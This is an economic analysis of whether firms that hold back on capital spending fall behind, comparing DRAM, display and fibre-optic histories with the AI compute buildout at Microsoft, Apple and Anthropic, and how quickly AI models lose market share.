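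Elpida sold slightly more DRAM than its American rival Micron in the quarter in which it filed for bankruptcy, $780 million compared with $759 million, according to eWeek's *Micron to Buy Bankrupt Elpida Memory for $750 Million*. Micron agreed to buy Elpida five months after the filing. Venkatesh and Abbott's *Micron acquires bankrupt Elpida to consolidate DRAM market* puts the price at $2.5 billion, of which $1.75 billion would go to creditors over seven years without interest.

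The takeover closed in the summer of 2013. In the April–June quarter just before, Elpida's business made a net profit of ¥39 billion on revenue of ¥130 billion. Its capacity was valuable, but its lenders had given up on it a little over a year too soon. The buyer had lower DRAM sales than Elpida but was able to take it over because it still had the money.

From 1993 to 2000, Samsung invested 4.7 times as much in DRAM each year as the average of the four largest Japanese producers, according to Lee. It kept expanding and upgrading in slumps while its rivals cut back, and it made money between 2010 and 2012 when they all made losses. Lee describes a cycle in which profits paid for better factories, which brought in more profits. This cycle seems to have increased Samsung's dominance, but causation also ran the other way. Samsung could invest through the slumps because it was already the strongest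 producer.

Siebert and Zulehner (2009) tried to separate the effect of timing from that of ability in the same industry. They estimated a model in which firms differ in productivity, learn as they produce and choose when to enter and leave each generation of DRAM. Investment in intangible assets, such as knowledge of a particular chip, explained a firm's presence in the market better than its date of entry did. In this industry at least, late entry seems to have been more a sign that a firm was failing than the reason it failed.

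By 2015 only three large DRAM producers remained, and Lee thought that high barriers to entry might end the old cycle of gluts and shortages. But the cycle returned, and new firms entered. CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016, more than forty years after the pioneers, lost heavily but survived with government support. By August 2026 it had up to 8% of the DRAM market and had become profitable because memory prices had soared, according to a column in Money Today (2026), a Korean newspaper. Few firms have a state to cover their losses for so long, so CXMT is better evidence that late entry is possible than that it is a good investment.

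### Flat-panel displays

Latecomers to the display industry did best by entering during a slump. Japanese firms built the industry and by the mid-1990s appeared to have a commanding lead, but Korean and then Taiwanese firms broke into it within a decade. Mathews found in *Strategy and the crystal cycle* (2005) that every successful entry came during a downturn and that no firm entered during an upturn.

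Samsung and LG entered the flat panel display market during the slump of 1995–96, and Taiwanese firms entered during the next two slumps, according to *Exploiting Opportunities during the Flat Panel Display Downturns* (2009), a short blog post. Samsung was late to the market, but it had been working on displays since the early 1990s and had earned no revenue from them for five years.

Industry sales compiled by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation Flat Panel Display Team (2006) fit this account. Sales fell from $8.6 billion in 1994 to $8.0 billion in 1995 and dipped again in 1998 and 2001, but recovered each time. Between 2001 and 2003 they nearly doubled, from $22.3 billion to $43.3 billion. A factory takes a year or more to build, so one started in a slump had a good chance of opening in a boom. Equipment and engineers were also easier to get when the established producers were cutting back.

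This strategy may look better than it is because of survivorship bias. Mathews's pattern describes successful entries, so it doesn't show how many firms planned to enter in a slump but ran out of money first. The Korean entrants belonged to large industrial groups that could absorb years of losses, which many potential entrants could not.

Even so, the display industry shows that a country or company with an early lead can be caught. Murtha and colleagues, in *Industry Creation and the New Geography of Innovation*, call the opposite assumption misleading for new knowledge-based industries. Eggers (2014), in *Competing Technologies and Industry Evolution*, used data on display makers from 1965 to 2005 and found that firms that committed too early to the technology that eventually won could find it harder to bring out the best product, while firms that waited too long had learned too little.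 Firms that began with the losing technology and then switched did surprisingly well, presumably because they had learned from their mistakes.

### Fibre-optic networks

The fibre boom of the late 1990s is the usual example of early builders losing everything and latecomers benefiting. Companies such as Global Crossing, Williams Communications, 360networks and Level 3 borrowed heavily to lay cables across continents and oceans. Internet traffic was doubling about once a year, but many in the industry believed it was doubling every few months. Better equipment at the ends of the cables also allowed each fibre to carry far more data. By 2001 there was much more fibre than anyone needed, and prices collapsed.

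Global Crossing, which started only in 1997, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with debts of about $12.4 billion. At the end of 2003, Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million. Tyco had spent roughly $3 billion on an undersea network and agreed in 2004 to sell it to the Indian company VSNL for $130 million. Another Indian company, Reliance, bought the cable operator FLAG Telecom for $207 million after FLAG had been through bankruptcy.

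These buyers paid a few cents for each dollar the builders had spent on the cables, which still worked. They could profit at prices that would have ruined the original owners, because they had so little capital to recover. Internet companies that owned no cables also gained, since the glut made it cheap to move data.

Whether a company failed depended more on its debt than on when it laid its cable. Some early builders survived. Level 3, among the heaviest spenders, avoided bankruptcy and in 2011 bought Global Crossing in a deal worth about $3 billion including debt. Nor did every bargain purchase pay off. The FLAG business, by then called Global Cloud Xchange, filed for bankruptcy again in 2019 under its new owner.

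Latecomers also had less to do in fibre than in memory chips or displays. VSNL needed only money and time for traffic to grow, whereas CXMT and the Korean display makers had to build their own factories and learn to run them.

### When lateness was fatal and when it paid

In these industries, investing late was most dangerous when prices fell quickly and late firms had no time to cut their costs before the next generation arrived. It was also dangerous when a market filled up. Disk makers could follow two years behind, but once a dozen firms were selling the new drives, there was little left to gain. A firm that paused could lose its position if it had no other profitable business and stronger rivals kept building.

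Late investors could succeed under two different sets of conditions. When equipment soon became obsolete, they could win by moving during a slump and then spending heavily, provided they had rich parent companies or a government behind them. They could also wait and buy existing assets, if those assets lasted longer than the companies that first owned them.

The most common cause of failure, though, was debt. Qimonda, Elpida and Global Crossing all had valuable technology or capacity but ran out of money before the market recovered. A laggard with plenty of cash would have been safer than any of them. It might have lost its market position by holding back, but in the chemical and hospital studies, early investment gave rivals a less permanent hold on that position than the theory of preemption suggests.

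None of these firms kept up while spending little indefinitely. Samsung, LG and CXMT started late but then invested on a very large scale. Intel is a more encouraging example for a low spender, because it gave up the race and prospered in another business.

The fibre example fits AI hardware poorly because fibre lasts much longer. A fibre-optic cable can work for 25 years or more. If demand takes five years to catch up with supply, someone who buys the cable then still gets about 80% of its life. AI capital that loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, would lose about three quarters of its value over the same five years. A server with an accounting life of six years would have one year left. New equipment can also make an old cable carry more data, but an old chip stays about as fast as it was while newer chips do more work for the same electricity.

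A company that plans to wait for a crash and buy AI chips cheaply therefore needs the crash to be short. After two years, the chips would keep a little over half their value. Buildings, sites and grid connections would be better bargains because they last much longer. The memory-chip industry is the closer precedent for AI chips, because latecomers there had to pay for a new generation of their own.

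## Firms that held back in the AI buildout

Three large firms have held back during the AI buildout. Microsoft paused while its rivals kept building, Apple has spent little throughout, and Anthropic bought less compute than OpenAI. These firms chose to hold back for reasons connected with their own prospects, so a researcher can't simply compare them with firms that spent more, as in a natural experiment where an outside event changes one firm's behaviour but not a similar firm's. Judging the effect of holding back means estimating what would have happened if they had spent more.

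### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft reacted to ChatGPT faster than any other hyperscaler. *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025) estimates that Microsoft signed more than 60% of new data-centre leases between January 2023 and June 2024. By then it had reserved more leased capacity than the other four hyperscalers combined. In mid-2024 it stopped signing new leases.

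Microsoft's pullback became public gradually. In March 2025, Babu and Lamba (2025) reported in *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* that analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen had counted 2 gigawatts of projects abandoned in six months. A month later, Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, reported that Microsoft had also frozen some of its own construction. In November, SemiAnalysis published a larger estimate in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025). The estimates cover different things and partly overlap, so they can't be added together.

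| Estimate | Size, gigawatts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TD Cowen, March 2025 | 2 | Projects in the US and Europe that Microsoft dropped in six months |
| SemiAnalysis, April 2025 | 1.5 | Microsoft's own construction, due to open in 2025 and 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis, November 2025 | over 3.5 | All paused capacity that Microsoft would have built by 2028 |

The 1.5 gigawatts mattered soonest because those sites already had power and permits. The 2 gigawatts were under non-binding letters of intent, according to Patel and colleagues, and Microsoft kept about 5 gigawatts of binding leases.

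Microsoft held back on some projects but kept investing. *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Noelle Walsh, the head of its cloud operations, as saying that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". Microsoft still planned to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in the year to June 2025.

TD Cowen's analysts thought that Microsoft had more capacity coming than its demand forecast justified, mainly because it had decided not to support extra training work for OpenAI. In January 2025 the two companies ended an agreement under which Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of compute. The Decoder's *Microsoft downshifts on data centers* cites another reason from SemiAnalysis, that Microsoft's own AI products were selling less well than expected.

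Microsoft kept buying chips but cut back on buildings. A firm that wanted to keep its options open would have done nearly the opposite, holding the sites and delaying the chips. Microsoft's letters of intent had cost it little and kept the sites from its rivals. After Microsoft gave up the sites, Google took over capacity abroad and Meta took over capacity in the United States, according to TD Cowen. SemiAnalysis also lists Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon as taking sites.

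### Business lost or business declined

OpenAI moved much of its training to Oracle and the developer Crusoe, which were building a 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas. It also signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave. By November 2025, Oracle had signed contracts with OpenAI worth more than $420 billion, all within a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the Oracle contracts to bring the company about $150 billion in gross profit. Over five years, that would average about $30 billion a year, or about 15% of Microsoft's gross profit in fiscal 2025.

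The forecast assumes that OpenAI can pay, and Oracle has had to borrow heavily to build the capacity. Oracle's shares rose 36% in one day in September 2025, when it disclosed its new backlog, but had lost the whole gain by mid-November. CoreWeave also won a lot of business, but by November 2026 its unsecured bonds yielded about 15%, according to the analyst Patience, which means lenders saw a serious risk of default.

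SemiAnalysis argues that Microsoft lost OpenAI's business because it built slowly and had too little faith in AI. The first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running more than two years after construction began. Oracle, by contrast, broke ground in Abilene in May 2024 and had part of the site working by September 2025.

Microsoft says it turned the work down. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2025 interview that he hadn't wanted the company to become the host for one enormous customer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues partly accept this account. They estimate that OpenAI would have made up close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, and that Oracle's AI business earns a return on capital of about 20%, compared with 35–40% for Microsoft as a whole.

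Each account seems right about a different part of the business. Microsoft had good reasons to decline some of OpenAI's training work, but those reasons don't explain why it then ran short of capacity for other customers. It had underestimated demand, so when it returned to the market in 2025 it had to rent chips from neoclouds and resell them at lower margins than it would have earned in its own data centers.

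It is harder to say whether the pause was a mistake at the time. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis thought its implications were less gloomy than they looked, but by November, after demand had risen, it was calling the episode a fumble. Microsoft may have made a sensible decision on the evidence it had and still have been hurt by it.

### Azure before and after

The pause shows up in Microsoft's capital spending, which barely grew between September 2024 and March 2025. The table uses the company's quarterly results, except for the June 2026 growth rate, which comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).

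| Quarter ending | Azure growth on a year earlier | Capex with finance leases, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 33% | 20.0 |
| March 2025 | 33% | 21.4 |
| September 2025 | 40% | 34.9 |
| June 2026 | 43% | 41 |
| September 2026 | 48% | 45.2 |

Azure's growth sped up after the pause, but this doesn't show that the pause was harmless. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so Azure's growth in 2025 came largely from projects that Microsoft had started before the pause. The frozen sites would have opened in 2025 and 2026.

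A comparison with the whole market is more informative. In the September quarter of 2025, Azure grew 40% while the cloud market, as measured by Synergy, grew 28%. A year later, Azure grew 48% and the market 55%. Azure went from outgrowing the market by 12 percentage points to trailing it by 7, at about the time the missing sites would have started to matter. Other things also changed, including Google's rapid growth and the arrival of newcomers such as SpaceX. Synergy also defines the market differently from how Microsoft defines Azure.

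OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of what Microsoft's frozen construction was worth. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year, so a gigawatt cost it around $13 billion a year. At that price, 1.5 gigawatts would earn Microsoft $20 billion a year, or 15% of Azure's current revenue. At the gross margin SemiAnalysis expects for Oracle, this would add about $7 billion to Microsoft's gross profit, or 4% of its current operating income.

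The true figure could be lower, because Microsoft has rented some of the capacity it didn't build, or higher if other customers pay more than OpenAI does. It would have to be many times higher to threaten Microsoft's survival.

Microsoft also recovered much of the business. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A year later Microsoft reported a backlog of $677 billion, up 73%. It expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and forecast Azure growth of up to 50%. Hood attributed part of the strong September quarter to engineers getting more work out of existing chips, so Microsoft was able to relieve some of the shortage without new buildings.

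### Apple's low spending

Apple never joined the buildout. Its capex was $12.7 billion in its 2025 fiscal year (Ioannou, 2026, *While big tech burns cash on AI, Apple waits*) and seems to have fallen the following year. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) gives operating cash flow of $145.1 billion for the year to September 2026 and quotes the analyst Neil Cybart's figure of $136 billion for free cash flow, which implies capex of about $9 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend about 80 times that in 2026.

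Apple buys access to other companies' frontier models instead of building its own. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT to its devices in 2024 and later chose Google's Gemini to power a new version of Siri, its voice assistant. Its payments for these models don't appear in its capex, but they seem to be small. Press reports in late 2025 put the price of the Gemini deal at about $1 billion a year.

The new Siri arrived late, and some analysts thought Apple was one or two years behind. Its customers don't seem to have minded. Apple (2026) reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year, up 15%, and net income of $132 billion, up 18%. iPhone sales rose 21%. Apple returned about $102 billion to shareholders, and Cybart calculated that its free cash flow was larger than that of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta combined. Its market value had first passed $4 trillion in October 2025, well before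 the new Siri was ready.

By these measures Apple is thriving, but it may not be in the same race as the hyperscalers. In a contest, a rival's spending reduces a firm's share of the prize, whereas Apple can buy better models at lower prices when the hyperscalers spend more. It also sells equipment to people who use those models. Advisor Perspectives' *Apple Is Winning the AI Spending Game by Not Playing It* reports that developers of AI agents bought so many Mac minis and Mac Studios in early 2026 that Apple expected shortages to last for months.

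The buildout does hurt Apple in one way, because data centres compete with phones for memory chips. *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports that Apple has raised prices across its range and still lost margin, and that its chief executive, John Ternus, called the increases in memory prices "unprecedented". Apple's gross margin in the September quarter was 47.9%, but about one percentage point of that came from tariff refunds. Without them, the margin would have been slightly below the 47.2% of a year earlier.

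Apple would be in the race if the assistant became more important to customers than the phone. Ioannou argues that Apple is betting against this. He expects models to become interchangeable, pointing to price cuts of 67% at Anthropic and 70–80% at Google, and thinks the profit will go to whoever owns the relationship with the user. If he is wrong, Apple could depend permanently on a few suppliers, one of which also makes phones. Apple's switch from OpenAI to Google shows that it has had a choice of supplier so far. But people keep their phones for years, so a serious problem might not show in Apple's sales for some time.

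It is also unclear what Apple could have gained by joining the buildout. Matching Meta's spending in 2026 would have used up all of Apple's free cash flow. Apple has no cloud business to rent out the spare capacity, so it would have needed to earn the money back from its own products. Its success is useful evidence about whether a company with a strong product can buy AI from others, but not about what would happen to a cloud provider that cut its capex to $9 billion.

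### Anthropic's smaller bet

Anthropic is the best of the three cases because OpenAI sells much the same product to many of the same customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also publicly explained his reasons. In December 2025 he suggested that some AI companies were taking too much risk with their commitments, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025), and two months later he gave the arithmetic.

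Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and a data centre takes one or two years to arrange. If Anthropic assumed that this growth would continue, it could order $1 trillion of compute for a year in which it expected $1 trillion in revenue. But if revenue then came to $800 billion, Amodei said, "no hedge on Earth" could save the company from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026).

A firm deciding how much compute to buy faces a version of what economists call the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. In a simple example, each dollar of compute brings in two dollars of sales, and next year's customers will need either $20 billion or $60 billion of compute, with equal probability.

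| Plan | Profit if demand is low, $ billion | Profit if demand is high, $ billion | Average, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 20 now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Buy 60 now | −20 | 60 | 20 |
| Buy 20 now, and 40 more at a 50% premium if demand is high | 20 | 40 | 30 |

The first two plans have the same average profit, so a firm that could not survive a $20 billion loss should choose the small order. The best plan is to buy little and top up later, as long as the premium for buying later is below 100%. But this works only if someone has spare compute when demand turns out to be high, and if customers don't leave in the meantime.

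### Whether Anthropic really bought less

Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI, though not by a huge margin. Epoch AI, a research group, measures each lab's compute by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The ranges in the table are its 90% confidence intervals. The power figures come from a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors in April 2026, so the one for Anthropic is a competitor's estimate. Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes the memo. The commitments come from Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which takes Anthropic's figure from the news site The Information.

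| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used, end of 2025, million H100 equivalents | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Power capacity, 2025, gigawatts | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Compute commitments, September 2026, $ billion | 750 | 517 |

Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic was "almost certainly well behind" OpenAI in compute in 2025. But Anthropic had about 50% more compute for each dollar of revenue, which was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, compared with $20 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic had plenty of compute for its sales at the time, but it was cautious and bought less than it would need for the growth it thought possible.

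That growth then happened. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion in February. Parekh cites a New York Times report that Amodei thought Anthropic might grow 80-fold that year, far more than the tenfold trend he had been unwilling to bet on. PitchBook puts Anthropic's share of business spending on language models at 40%, against 27% for OpenAI.

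### The price of running short

Anthropic couldn't meet all of this demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that by April 2026 paying customers were running into outages and usage limits, and that when Anthropic tightened its limits at busy times, OpenAI announced it would double its own. OpenAI had told its investors that "compute is the ballgame". Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* describes developers going back to OpenAI, which by then had new capacity coming.

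The shortage lasted. *Patience* cites a November 2026 survey in which 62% of companies using Claude, Anthropic's model, had seen limits slow or block their work in the past 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Claude's users may need more compute, since programming agents use far more of it than chatbots, but the gap is large.

No AI lab could have avoided the shortage of computing capacity entirely. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens (pieces of text) the world's chips could process was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Anthropic would probably have earned more in 2026 if it had ordered more capacity in 2025, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much more.

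To catch up, Anthropic followed something like the third plan in the newsvendor example. Between May and October 2026, it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity. This compute is more expensive and came to $5.0 billion in one quarter, according to the company's share prospectus, as cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). The SpaceX deals could also end early, since either side will be able to cancel them in 2027 with 90 days' notice.

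SpaceX had this capacity because xAI had built very large data centres for its own models. Anthropic's restraint therefore worked partly because a competitor had built more than it needed. If every lab had been as careful, Anthropic would have found much less to rent. The case has limited lessons for other firms because buying late can't work for everyone at once.

Lenders also helped. In November 2025 Anthropic announced a building programme worth $50 billion, more than five times its annual revenue at the time. Investors nonetheless agreed to lend $34.5 billion for over a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, which Anthropic would lease for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, guaranteed most of the debt. The guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest and the rest pays 8.5%. Much of this money was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so a lab that has fallen behind in compute can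 finance a recovery if suppliers want its business enough. A lab with less promising products might not get the same terms.

Anthropic is no longer holding back. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Estimates of its total commitments since September 2026 range from $517 billion to about $895 billion, depending on the date and on whether they include chip leases and conditional deals. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion in commitments that depend on a supplier's financing or permits, or that one side can cancel.

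Amodei's bankruptcy problem has therefore returned on a larger scale. Anthropic owes about $70 billion for compute over the next twelve months, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. But Anthropic can bear the risk much better than it could a year ago. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, and in November it raised about $81 billion more by selling shares at a valuation near $1.5 trillion.

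If Anthropic had raised that money a year earlier, it would have had to give up a far larger share of the company. The usual models omit this benefit of waiting because they treat the cost of capital as fixed. OpenAI made the larger bet and, by PitchBook's figures, lost nearly $7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.7 billion. But Anthropic's revenue grew because customers wanted its programming tools, not because it had bought less compute. Its caution would have looked wise for a different reason if growth had been ordinary, but with the same growth and more compute, it might be further ahead.

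### How share prices reacted

Share prices might show what investors think of holding back, but a price can move for many reasons on the same day. Economists use event studies to isolate the effect of one kind of news. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, and subtract that from its actual return on the day of the announcement:

abnormal return = R − (a + b × M)

Here R is the share's return, M is the market's return, and a and b come from the share's past behaviour. Averaging the result over many announcements removes much of the remaining noise.

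In the classic 1985 study of capex, John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that shares in American industrial companies tended to rise when the companies announced more capex than expected and fall when they announced less. Oil companies that raised their spending on exploration were an exception. Investors seem to have thought the industry was already exploring too much.

The single-day share price reactions to AI capex are much weaker evidence. On the day in March 2025 when TD Cowen's report of abandoned projects came out, Microsoft's shares fell by a little over 1%, about as much as the S&P 500 (1.1%) and less than the technology-heavy Nasdaq (2%). Microsoft's abnormal return was therefore close to zero, so the fall doesn't show that investors punished the company for pausing.

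Share price moves in October 2026 seemed to favour restraint, though other factors may also explain them. Meta's shares fell after it raised its capex forecast and reported negative free cash flow, and Alphabet's fell sharply. Microsoft's rose after a quarter in which its cash capex was 14% below analysts' forecasts, according to 凤凰网. But Azure had also grown 48%, when analysts expected about 45%, so the shares might have risen just as much if capex had matched forecasts. Alphabet's investors were also worried about search advertising.

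Investors' attitude to Apple changed even though its strategy stayed the same. Analysts used to press the company on whether it was spending too little, but none of them asked about capex on its spring 2026 earnings call. Axios similarly cites a Bloomberg report that investors in private companies had become less eager to buy OpenAI shares, partly because Anthropic had been more disciplined. Both shifts came after good results, so investors may have been responding more to the results than to the restraint.

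A proper test would need to measure the surprises in both capex and revenue at each announcement to separate their effects. The four largest hyperscalers have reported about 60 times in total since the start of 2023, but they report within days of one another and often respond to the same news, so the number of independent observations is much smaller.

### What three cases can show

Any one of these three surviving firms is enough to refute the claim that holding back always ruins a firm, but together they are weak evidence of how often it does. If holding back ruined a firm half of the time, there would still be a 12.5% chance that all three survived. Three survivors out of three rule out only failure rates above about 63% at the 95% confidence level, and only if the firms are a random sample.

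Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic are not representative of the firms that held back. Microsoft and Apple are among the most profitable companies in history, and Anthropic had one of the fastest-growing products. Firms that held back because they lacked money are easier to overlook. Adept, a start-up that built AI agents, belongs in the sample as much as Apple does. In 2024 it decided against raising the money it would have needed to keep developing its own large models, and most of its leading staff moved to Amazon.

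All three firms also held back during a boom. When demand exceeds supply, a firm with too little capacity turns customers away but can charge high prices for the capacity it has. Holding back would probably turn out better in a slump, because the main danger then would be idle data centres.

Comparing a laggard with its rivals is also difficult because the laggard's decision affects them. If Microsoft gives up a contract worth $10 billion a year and Oracle takes it, Microsoft's annual revenue falls by $20 billion relative to Oracle's, although Microsoft has lost only $10 billion. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI has the same flaw, because every developer who switched from Claude to ChatGPT over Claude's usage limits counts twice.

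## How late or compute-poor developers catch up

Microsoft, Apple and Anthropic held back by choice. Other developers are short of compute because they started late, lack money or can't legally buy the best chips. Their chances of reaching the frontier depend partly on how long a leading model keeps its advantage, which seems to be a matter of months.

### How quickly a model loses its customers

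In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu measured how fast models lose business on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from almost every major developer. They reconstructed weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026 for 358 model versions. They counted a version as frontier if it was in the top tenth for capability when it came out.

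A typical frontier version lost half its share of the marketplace's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, three quarters within twenty weeks, and 96% within a year. A trained model doesn't wear out, so nearly all of this loss came from newer models. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, and the developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the calculation treats buyers' loyalty to a developer. Price competition caused almost none of the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 18% of the marketplace's revenue but had less than 1% a year after its launch.

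A version's revenue didn't always fall when its market share did. OpenRouter's market grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale a year later earned only 8% less. But OpenRouter grew faster than the industry. If its market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen 67–78%.

Rapid obsolescence helps a latecomer, because a customer who chose the best model last spring may already be looking for another. It also punishes any developer that stops. In the model that Zhang, Zhang and Xu fit to the data, a product's share falls at a yearly rate of

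θ × (1 − s) × g

where s is its current share, g is the yearly growth in its rivals' capability and θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability. With the paper's estimates of 2.74 for θ and 1.03 for g, a developer with 27% of the market that stopped releasing models would at first lose about 4% of its share each week. The rate rises as the share shrinks. After three months the developer would have about 15% of the market, after six months 8% and after a year 2%. The real decline would start more slowly, because buyers take several weeks to move.

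If all the developers of closed models stopped releasing new ones at the same time, each would at first lose only about 1% of its market share a week to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This estimate assumes that open-weight developers would keep improving their models at the same pace without new closed models to learn from, which is doubtful.

A lagging developer loses share more slowly in some kinds of work than in others. Frontier models lost half their share of programming in nine weeks, but took about seven months to lose half their share of role-play. In translation they lost no share during the first year. A developer that can't keep up in programming may therefore last longer in a market where buyers care less about small differences in capability.

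OpenRouter's data probably overstate how easily customers leave. Its buyers are mostly software developers who want to be able to switch and can do so by changing one piece of text in their programs. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which switch more slowly once they have tested a model and built it into their systems. The data also exclude AI developers' own consumer apps, which usually move everyone to the newest version on the day of its release, so the old version disappears quickly but the customer stays with the same company.

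Even on OpenRouter, developers kept their leading positions much longer than their models did. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks. It stayed ahead by replacing its own models, and its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's. When a release put a developer ahead of the other leaders, on average about 40% of its capability lead remained a year later, although this estimate is imprecise. The revenue it had gained did not measurably decline over that year.

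A short product life can also make entry harder. Zhang, Zhang and Xu calculate that a model costing between $0.1 billion and $1 billion to train would need to be earning roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to recover its training cost. A latecomer with few customers would struggle to do that before its model was out of date.

### Taking turns in the lead

Suppose three developers with equally good models each have 27% of the market, and open-weight models have the rest. By the paper's estimates, a developer that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, about three and a half months of frontier progress, raises its share to 46%, a gain of 19 percentage points. One that falls the same distance behind drops to 14%, a loss of 13 points. Because the gain from leading is larger than the loss from lagging, an occasional large jump is more attractive than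 matching every small step.

Zhang, Zhang and Xu treat this as a game between two equal developers. Each month, each developer can either pay a fixed cost to release a model at the research frontier or let its current model age. Each does better by waiting until its rival's model is older, so the two never release in the same month and the lead alternates.

| Cost of a release, % of yearly market revenue | Releases per developer per year | Changes of leader per year |
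|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 1–3 | No stable pattern | – |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Leads alternate in the game, which assumes that either firm can return to the frontier in one step, at any time and for the same fixed price, however far behind it is. In the paper's alternative version, where developers build capability gradually, one that is 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one that is equally far ahead invests enough to keep pace with the frontier. Leads may therefore persist if compute-poor developers have to make up lost ground gradually.

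### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are now between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on a common scale of capability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to the open model's release.

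| Model | Developer | Year | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 |

These five models show no clear trend. They also show that a company's total capex is a poor guide to how far behind its models are. Amazon spends more than any other firm, yet its model, Ergo, was nearly four months further behind at release than Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Amazon rents out much of its compute, so only part of its capex could have contributed to Ergo.

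Estimates of how far open-weight models lag the closed frontier vary with the test. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a four-month estimate by Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox. Zhang, Zhang and Xu found that the capability gap roughly halved between early 2024 and May 2026, which at the frontier's average pace would be a fall from about nine months to four and a half.

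All these estimates compare publicly available models, so they leave out whatever the leading labs are keeping private. A stable lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a report by the evaluation group METR, which found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the frontier as a whole has sped up that much, a three-month lag now means missing as much progress as a six-month lag did in early 2025.

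Many customers don't need the newest capabilities. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that raised Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A developer can stay a few months behind the leaders and still take business from them by charging less.

### Better algorithms

Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of about six each year. A developer with a sixth of a leader's training compute could therefore match the leader's present model in about a year, if it had the same methods as the leader. With a tenth, it would need about fifteen months.

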